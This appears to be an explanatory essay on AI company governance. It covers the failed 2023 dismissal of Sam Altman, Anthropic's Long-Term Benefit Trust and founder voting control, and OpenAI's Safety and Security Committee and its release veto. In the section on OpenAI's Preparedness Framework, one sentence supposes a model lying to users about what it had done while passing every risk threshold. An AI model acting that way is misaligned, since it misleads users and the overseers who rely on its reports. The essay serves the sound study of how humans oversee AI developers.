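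This better explains why employees wanted Altman back than why they threatened to leave. If they had all moved to Microsoft, the shares they hoped to sell would have become nearly worthless. The threat made financial sense only if they thought the sale would fall through without Altman anyway, or that a new employer would make up some of the loss.

Money was probably not their only motive. In the letter they complained about how the directors had carried out the dismissal, and they had heard almost nothing about the reasons for it. Murati testified that she backed Altman's return because she thought the company was in danger of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing. In his deposition he denied having worried about his own shares, although he had a large stake, worth about $5 billion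 by November 2025, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Signing was also much easier than resigning. Employees risked little by adding their names once the interim chief and most of their colleagues had signed, and those who refused might have had an awkward time if Altman returned. The 95% figure is therefore good evidence that hardly anyone would openly side with the board, but weaker evidence of how many would have left. Altman later told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

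### What Microsoft and the other investors could do

An employee who resigned alone would have given up a good job without changing anything. For 700 people to leave together and continue their work, they needed an employer with enough money, computers and legal access to the technology. Microsoft had all three: it already supplied OpenAI's computing, and the 2023 investment deal had given it access to OpenAI's intellectual property, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) recounts. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had reportedly done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match their pay.

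Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Murati shared this concern and on Monday morning asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that researchers would not go to Google's Demis Hassabis or to Musk. Without Microsoft's offer, the staff might have scattered among several competitors, and some might have stayed at OpenAI.

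The offer also weakened the directors' best argument for standing firm. During the crisis, executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. That is defensible as a statement of the board's duties, because a nonprofit exists to serve its purpose, not to survive at any cost, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Once Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, destroying OpenAI would only have moved the work to a company that answered to shareholders, with no nonprofit board above it.

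Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". If she was right on Sunday night, the threat of resignations alone should not have moved them. But the prospect of the whole project moving to Microsoft gave even a director willing to sacrifice the company a reason to settle. This explanation is partly a guess, because the directors' reasons for giving in are less well documented than their reasons for firing Altman. Sutskever's change of mind did not decide the outcome by itself, because the board had four members once Altman and Brockman were gone, and the other three could still have outvoted him.

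The investors' other threats were slower or weaker. They could refuse to put in more money or pull out of the share sale. They could also sue, though they had invested in a company whose controlling board owed its first duty to the mission. Microsoft could have made it harder for OpenAI to get computing power, and the directors would have known this without Nadella mentioning it.

Microsoft influenced who joined the new board but did not control the choice. Musk's lawyers presented the texts from Tuesday as proof that Microsoft controlled a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. He acknowledged objecting to two candidates because of their ties to competitors. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following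 March. But Summers became a director despite Smith's objection.

None of the directors Nadella suggested had a background in safety. When asked why, he said he had not thought safety was the problem. He thought OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep it from collapsing.

### What the directors lost by explaining so little

Nadella had no warning of the dismissal and thought a director should have called him first. In conversations afterwards he asked what Altman had done. He testified that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so deeply involved with OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Without details, he speculated that jealousy or miscommunication was behind the dismissal. Employees had no more information than he did. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning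 staff to say there had been "an evil coup". If so, many employees heard Altman's version first and never heard a full answer to it.

Before the vote, Sutskever sent the independent directors his 52-page memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He thought that if Altman learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

That reason no longer applied once the directors had dismissed Altman, but publishing their evidence would have been difficult. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, so releasing them would have exposed her as a source. The directors had also not checked many of the claims, and they could have been sued for a false accusation against Altman. Their hurried preparation therefore probably contributed to their silence.

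Murati was the ally the directors most needed. In September 2022 she had written Altman a list of complaints, including that constant panic about projects and people was causing chaos. A year later she gave Sutskever much of his material, and Toner testified that what the two of them said substantially advanced the directors' own concerns. But after the dismissal, Toner said, Murati was "remarkably passive" and showed no interest in telling her team about her part in it. She would stay on as interim chief only if the directors made the decision look legitimate. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own support could decide it.

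Toner has an obvious interest in blaming someone else for the collapse. Murati had complained about how Altman managed the company, but that didn't commit her to helping remove him, and she may have been appalled by how the directors did it. The directors should have found out before the vote whether she would defend the decision to the staff. If she wouldn't, they needed a different interim chief or more time. According to her texts, they had explained all their reasons to her by Sunday night, but by then she was working to bring Altman back.

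Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He had worked with many of them for years, so it is hard to blame the mistake entirely on outside directors who didn't know the company.

### The directors' case and the case for Altman

According to the former directors, no single act led to the dismissal. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She also accused him of manipulating the board's processes. McCauley described repeated crises that she blamed on his behaviour, complaints from senior leaders, and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. The disputed statements about safety approvals were part of this pattern, which left the directors unable to trust what he told them.

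One allegation was that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner from the board, after Toner published a paper in October 2023 that included some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. The allegation comes from *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an anonymously reposted article and therefore a weak source. Sutskever confirmed that he had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and supported it at some point. He recalled her paper as praising Anthropic and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director.

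Altman denied being dishonest. His supporters could also point out that many of the complaints sound like ordinary problems at a fast-growing company. Murati called her concerns "completely management related", although she also testified that Altman had told her something untrue about a safety review. Sutskever testified that the directors briefly considered merging with Anthropic, which made it easier to suspect that they cared more about changing who ran OpenAI than about Altman's candour. Sutskever disliked the idea, so the other directors might describe the episode differently.

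The most damaging evidence against the directors' process comes from Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him, which happened after several directors left. Yet Sutskever did little to verify what he put in his memo. He wrote that Altman had lost an earlier position at Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never asked Lightcap about it. It "didn't occur" to him to interview several other people whose experiences he cited. He suggested witnesses in the memo for the directors to contact, but did not know whether anyone had contacted them.

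Asked about this in 2025, Sutskever said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said he had not learned any facts that changed his view. His testimony is therefore strong evidence that the directors investigated badly, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about Altman.

### The March 2024 review

In December 2023, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself.

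WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement accurately gave their reasons. It found that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, but that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders, and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Taylor added that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

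WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is limited support for him, because boards are rarely obliged to dismiss a chief executive. The directors only had to judge whether they could still trust him, and the lawyers agreed that they no longer did.

Another finding was that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This seems to conflict with the testimony about safety approvals, but both could be true if the directors were not worried that a particular model was dangerous but doubted whether Altman would tell them if one was. That doubt would still be a safety problem because the board was meant to oversee safety.

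The review has limits as independent evidence. A committee of two directors commissioned it and decided what to publish, and Altman had proposed both of them for the board. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Even so, outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the former directors' evidence or whether it tested individual accusations. The board followed the committee's recommendation to endorse the rehiring of Altman and Brockman, and at the same time gave Altman back his board seat.

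### What the 2026 verdict decided

Musk's lawsuit put much of this evidence on the public record. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a profit-making business, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove both men from their jobs. His lawyers used Altman's dismissal, and Microsoft's part in reversing it, as evidence that the two men were dishonest and no longer served the nonprofit's mission.

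On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). The verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. Musk said he would appeal.

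The verdict kept Altman in his job without clearing or condemning him. The jurors did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust, and nobody had asked them whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers had also repeatedly stopped the lawyers from arguing about AI safety. The sworn testimony remains useful, though most of it came from people who had a personal stake in how others saw the dismissal.

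### Why the dismissal failed

The simplest explanation for the board's reversal is that formal power fails when no important constituency supports it. Employees could leave, Microsoft could hire them, and investors could withhold money, while the directors had only their formal right to decide. OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, but humanity as a whole had no way to apply similar pressure on the board's behalf. Unlike medical review boards, the directors also had no regulator to back them.

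This explanation is too strong as a general rule, though. Boards dismiss popular chief executives fairly often without losing almost the entire staff. OpenAI's directors also had potential supporters in Murati and the other senior leaders who had complained, but failed to organise them. The directors were partly responsible for their own lack of support, so the case does not show that a board in their position was bound to lose.

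Another view is that the directors' power was sound but they used it badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, Nadella called it "amateur city", and WilmerHale listed much the same faults. Better preparation would have required no new legal power. The directors would have interviewed witnesses themselves, hired outside lawyers, secured an interim chief who would defend the decision, and phoned Nadella before the announcement.

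But preparation took time, and the directors thought they might not have it. They had four votes out of six. If Toner had left, the margin would have been three to two, and one more change of mind would have ended the attempt. Each extra witness also made a leak more likely. Even with good preparation, Microsoft would have had the money, the computers and access to the technology. Preparation might have persuaded a few hundred employees to stay and made Nadella hesitate. That could have been enough, but the board would probably still have lost much of the company's value.

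Firing Altman may also have been too drastic. If the directors could not rely on what he told them, they could have ordered the safety reviewers to report to them directly, appointed an independent chair, or commissioned an outside inquiry while he stayed in his post. They could also have removed him from the board but kept him as chief executive. Employees would have had much less reason to revolt over a change to reporting lines, and the share sale could have continued.

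Under the settlement of 21 November, Altman ran the company without a board seat while lawyers investigated. If the directors had imposed those terms a week earlier instead of firing him, they might have kept their own seats. One objection is that remedies short of dismissal work only if the chief executive cooperates, and directors who believed Altman had misled them about oversight had reason to think he would find ways around more of it. Still, if he had refused to cooperate, they could have shown the staff a record of his refusal, which would have been far more persuasive than a sentence about candour.

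The directors who fired Altman may have partly succeeded. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, and an outside review took place. In March 2024 the board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Altman probably would not have accepted all of this voluntarily.

| Period | Directors |
|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
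| 17 to 21 November 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the settlement | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo |
| From March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Altman |

Altman was off the board for less than four months. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The board later gained a committee that could halt a release, but by then it had different directors and had faced further outside pressure. In May 2026, the board included Altman but only one of the four directors who had signed his dismissal, D'Angelo.

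## 2023 to 2026: Anthropic's trust and the power to elect directors

When OpenAI's directors began to give in during November 2023, no one had the power to replace them with people willing to hold out. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had announced a body with that power two months earlier. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors, though it has no general veto over releases. Anthropic kept the trust when its shares began trading in November 2026, but it gave its seven founders a majority of the vote on most other matters, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

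### How the trust chooses directors

The trustees' task is to make sure that Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, balances its shareholders' financial interests against its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, so a profitable release should not make them richer.

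The trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove certain directors. At first, the trust could elect one of five directors. It gained the right to elect a second in July 2024 and a third, making a majority, in November 2024. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four. The Class T stock has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

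| Date | Trustees | Directors chosen by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson are the first five | |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | |
| May 2024 | | Jay Kreps joins |
| May 2025 | | Reed Hastings joins |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins | |
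| February 2026 | | Chris Liddell joins |
| April 2026 | | Vas Narasimhan joins |
| May 2026 | | Kreps resigns |
| June or July 2026 (accounts differ) | Ben Bernanke joins | |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | |

The trust was slow to use its right to a majority. It had the right from November 2024 but did not have four directors on the board until Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026. Kreps left on 22 May, so the majority lasted little more than five weeks. His seat was still empty in early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the company's charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. (Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell. loops worked out by elimination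 that it was the trust.)

The trustees' independence is also open to question. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees, and that Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But trustees who can move into management have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they own no stock.

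Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. The trustees at that time were the head of a global health charity (Shah), the head of a national security think tank (Fontaine), a former chair of the Federal Reserve (Bernanke) and an astrophysicist (Stubbs). Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, had left two and a half years earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". People with these backgrounds can probably judge whether a chief executive is being honest with them, but they would have to rely on somebody else's analysis in a technical dispute about whether a model is dangerous.

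### What the trust can do about a release

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), had described the trust as able to block important decisions. The two descriptions may be compatible. As loops points out, the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust could try to stop them through its directors. This requirement did not itself let the trust veto those actions, although the trust may have had further rights in agreements that Anthropic had not published.

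Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the trust an advisory role. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. If they decided to release it, they had to tell the board and the trust first. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Two years later, Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a model.

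For a single release on a short timetable, the power to elect directors is a poor substitute for a veto. Suppose the trustees hear on Monday that executives will release a model on Friday, and the trustees think it is unsafe. They can advise against the release and ask the directors they elected to order a delay, but those directors don't have to obey. If they refuse, the trustees can replace them, but the new directors would need time to study the evidence and vote. By then the model would probably be out.

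The power to elect directors is more useful against problems that build up over months, such as a neglected safety team or a chief executive who keeps misleading the board. Directors have a legal right to inspect the company's records, which an outside committee may have to negotiate for. Directors can also replace executives, change their pay or give a safety committee a veto. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Executives who expect to answer to the trust's directors for years also have a reason to take advice seriously before any vote. All of this requires directors who are willing to disagree with management, and the trustees can't be sure they are choosing such people.

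### The founders' share

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve voting control for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders exercise this control through a single Class F share, held by a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. It gives the founders no vote on the four directors the trust chooses.

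Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together never have more than 49.9% of all votes. Amazon, Google and other business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote unless the law requires one.

The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake, which is around 10% of Anthropic. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies that there are about 17 billion shares overall. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2% but leave them with 50.1% of the votes.

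The founders can use the Class F share's voting power only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The power ends once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. KSL adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for an outsider to take over the company quickly.

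The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust still has the final say over its own four seats, but a senior executive now helps run the board's search for directors.

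### Who can overrule the trust

Critics on AI safety forums argued in 2024 that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the detailed rules, and the critics saw no evidence that the trust could do anything the stockholders opposed.

In 2023, Anthropic had called the trust an experiment and disclosed that very large majorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent if it worked badly. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. Having some override is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise go badly wrong with nobody able to correct them. But the disclosure did not answer the complaint about secrecy, because outsiders could not work out how hard the override was to use.

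Some of the voting thresholds later became public. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, from November 2025 amending the charter's provisions on the trust required either 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders or 85% of the company's voting power. loops examined the charter after an amendment in September 2026 and found that it had no clause letting other shareholders override the trust. Even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

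The October filing made it clearer who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders to do so if they have the employees' support. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes on only a few matters. The earlier figures of 75% and 85% don't show what vote is now required, because Anthropic set them before Class E or Class F stock existed. But even a high threshold might not protect the trust in a crisis. At OpenAI, so many employees backed Altman that a 90% employee threshold would not have saved the directors.

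In June 2026, Gioino (2026) reported in *Harvard Law* on academic criticism of Anthropic, under a headline about "a safety mission Wall Street can veto". The new shares largely address that worry, because public investors cannot outvote the founders and have no vote on the trust's directors. But the people who can overrule the trust are now the executives it is supposed to check and the staff who work for them. Requiring the employees' agreement is better than letting the founders act alone, because many employees joined Anthropic for its stated concern for safety. They also own stock, though, and would lose money if a dispute hurt the company.

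### No public opposition so far

The trust is not known to have publicly opposed Anthropic's management. It has not announced the removal of a director or criticised a release. According to loops, Kreps appears to have left the board voluntarily, presumably because of a conflict of interest.

Outsiders can learn little about the trust's influence from this record, as with an unused veto, especially since the trustees advise executives in private. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its recommendations and Meta has to respond to them, so outsiders can at least count refusals. The trust has no duty to make public filings. If it published a yearly list of the decisions it had advised on and whether executives followed the advice, outsiders could begin to tell whether the trust influences executives or defers to them.

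### If the trust's directors tried to dismiss the chief executive

The trust has never openly used its power against management, so only a hypothetical dispute can test its rules. Suppose the directors elected by the trust decide that Dario Amodei has misled them about safety and want to dismiss him, but the other founders, most of the staff and the large investors want him to stay.

With all seven seats filled, the four directors elected by the trust can outvote the other three to dismiss the chief executive. If one of the four seats is empty, as one was in October 2026, the vote could split three to three and the motion would fail. The chief executive could not use his power to break ties, because he has a conflict of interest in a vote on his own job. The trustees would therefore first have to fill the seat with somebody willing to vote for the dismissal.

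| Party | What it can lawfully do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's four directors | Dismiss the chief executive and appoint a successor | Make the staff work for the successor |
| The trustees | Replace any of the four who change their minds | Stop the founders and employees from overruling the trust |
| The founders | Elect the other three directors and ask the employees to help overrule the trust | Remove the trust's directors or reinstate the chief executive |
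| The employees | Vote their Class E shares on the override, or resign | Choose directors |
| Investors | Sell their shares, refuse new money or sue | Outvote the founders or elect the trust's directors |

The founders could not use their 50.1% to reinstate Amodei. Delaware's courts leave the choice of officers to the directors, as the *Gorman* ruling on removal bylaws showed. Adding board seats wouldn't help, because the trust's directors must hold a majority of however many seats the company authorises. The founders also couldn't amend the charter on their own, because in Delaware the board must propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's directors would control the board. The founders would have to use an override already built into the structure, which would require persuading the employees.

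Investors could complain that the dismissal had wiped out much of the company's value, but Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would help the directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors could not have turned down a price as high as Elon Musk's just because they distrusted him as a buyer, and that public benefit status is meant to avoid that situation. Anthropic's directors could similarly defend the dismissal as serving the company's purpose, provided they had investigated properly and had no personal interest in the outcome.

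A refusal to provide new money would also take time to hurt Anthropic. It had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could pay its staff for a long while. But it had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it could not meet those commitments for long if customers and lenders lost confidence. Amazon and Google, which supply much of that computing power, could offer jobs to Anthropic's staff as Microsoft did to OpenAI's, even though they have no voting shares.

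The trust would give Anthropic's directors one protection that OpenAI's directors lacked. If a few days of pressure made a director waver, the trustees, who have no jobs or shares at Anthropic to lose, could appoint someone firmer. But joining a revolt might be easier at Anthropic, because employees could vote to overrule the trust and keep their jobs, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their way.

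A formal vote might still give the directors time to show employees their evidence. Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, twice as long as it took to reverse Altman's dismissal, although shareholders can act faster by written consent if the charter allows it. If the evidence convinced enough employees, the founders could not override the trust and the dismissal would stand. If nearly all employees sided with Amodei, the founders could lawfully override the trust, and even if they didn't, the directors would have hardly anyone left to run the company.

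The founders would risk their voting power if they resigned in protest. If leaving Anthropic also took them out of their joint company, and fewer than three founders remained in it for 90 days, they would lose their 50.1%. The trust would then be the most powerful voter left. A founder who wanted to defeat the trust would do better to stay and campaign among the staff.

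## 2024 to 2026: OpenAI's committee with power to halt a release

Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a general veto over releases. Since October 2025, two state attorneys general have been able to go to court to defend that veto. The committee's chair has testified that it formally asked for delays twice. The best-known halt came in September 2026, when OpenAI abandoned its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before the planned launch. No published account shows that the committee ordered the halt.

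### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, which the full board could reject. Altman was one of the four directors first appointed to it. OpenAI announced that five senior technical staff would also be members, including the heads of preparedness and security. The committee's first task was to evaluate the company's safety processes, so these staff members were partly reviewing their own work.

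That September the board turned it into an independent committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman and the technical staff were no longer members. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, "along with the full board", could now delay a release over safety concerns. This left it unclear whether the committee could hold back a model that the other directors wanted to release. Five months later, OpenAI (2025) described the power as the committee's, without mentioning the full board.

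At that stage the directors could still have taken back the committee's power to halt a release, but OpenAI's restructuring made that much harder. In December 2024 the company proposed to separate its business from the nonprofit, which would have kept no control over safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where OpenAI is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The attorneys general then set conditions for not objecting.

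### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Under this agreement, the committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks and can halt its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

Those thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, which senior management can accept or reject. Without the clause on thresholds, executives could have answered any refusal by saying that the model had passed. The clause also covers faults that the thresholds don't measure.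 For example, a model could lie to users about what it had done and still stay below every threshold, because the thresholds deal with biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI research.

Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and, as the committee's chair, cannot sit on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He is also entitled to the information its directors regularly get, plus anything extra they get on safety. This is an improvement on the earlier joint review with Microsoft, whose workings OpenAI's directors sometimes learned about by chance. But his right to information doesn't cover what executives keep from the company's directors.

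The company's charter must also require its directors to decide safety and security matters by considering only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests that directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh. The rule also covers the committee's decisions. It protects directors who halt a profitable release from the complaint that they ignored profit. It does less to restrain directors who want to approve a release, because they can usually argue that humanity will benefit from having a better model sooner.

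Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, obtained nearly the same commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### Who would enforce a refusal

If the company's executives released a model that the committee had refused to approve, the nonprofit would have to sue, because the committee's approval right rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The nonprofit's board could also remove the company's directors, whom it alone can appoint. But almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. If they had backed the release there, they would have to decide whether to sue over their own decision or remove themselves.

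The attorney general of either California or Delaware could take the nonprofit's directors to court for neglecting their duty to the mission. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California and OpenAI agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes over their agreement, which OpenAI cannot end without the state's written consent. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI failed to meet the conditions.

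An attorney general would first have to find out about the release. OpenAI must give California advance notice before materially changing the committee's authority, but no clause requires it to report that executives have overridden the committee. Senior executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but the agreement doesn't provide for meetings with the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter could still phone the office, though, and a dispute this serious would be hard to keep quiet.

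A lawsuit would also take longer than a release. An attorney general would have to persuade a judge, unlike the federal officials who suspended research at Johns Hopkins on their own authority. The California agreement lists no fines. The state also has an interest in OpenAI's success. The agreement's preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits, and its first condition is about keeping the headquarters in California. An attorney general might hesitate to seek an order that could badly damage the company.

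Even so, openly defying the committee would be a bad risk for executives, because the release would be public and any member could reveal that the committee had refused it. Telling the committee too little, or treating a decision as outside its remit, would be easier because there would then be no refusal to enforce.

### The structure's weak points

The campaign Not For Private Gain had urged the attorneys general to block OpenAI's original plan. In the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), its organisers called the approval right the most important improvement on that plan but doubted that the nonprofit would use it well.

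Their main worry was that the nonprofit's board and the company's board were almost identical. In November 2025, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also serve on the company's board. The attorneys general had required a second such director within a year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had still not named one after ten months. OpenAI had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both men run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

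That same month the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had left Anthropic's trust in 2024, would join the nonprofit's board and the committee. He would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment satisfies Delaware's requirement that two directors not sit on the company's board. California's condition is less clear. It requires a "current" nonprofit director, in addition to the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, OpenAI needed to take an existing director off the company's board. That would have reduced the overlap more directly, but Christiano is probably more useful to the committee than whoever OpenAI would have moved.

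Christiano is willing to criticise the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this to an acceptable level. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he can judge technical evidence without relying on a manager's summary. But his colleagues can outvote him. If the other members named in 2024 are all still on the committee, three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

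The committee's exact powers are also hard for outsiders to establish. The nonprofit's board defined many of them in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published two years later. The contract with the company is not public either, so it is unclear what counts as a safety decision. Not For Private Gain asks, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. California must receive the contract with the company, so the official most likely to enforce it should know its terms. Employees and journalists don't know them, which makes it harder for them to notice and report it when executives bypass the committee.

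The committee's members work part-time. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit had no chief executive either. But the company's contract with the nonprofit requires it to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. Its directors could ask for a team of engineers to check the company's safety tests, and if they haven't, they share the blame with the company's executives.

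The campaigners also objected that shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. This seems a smaller problem. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares in October 2025, so removing a director against its wishes would take about 90% of the other votes. Shareholders can't choose the replacement, and they can't remove anyone from the nonprofit's board or from the committee. OpenAI was reportedly planning to go public by 2027, and the threat would grow if it issued many new shares then.

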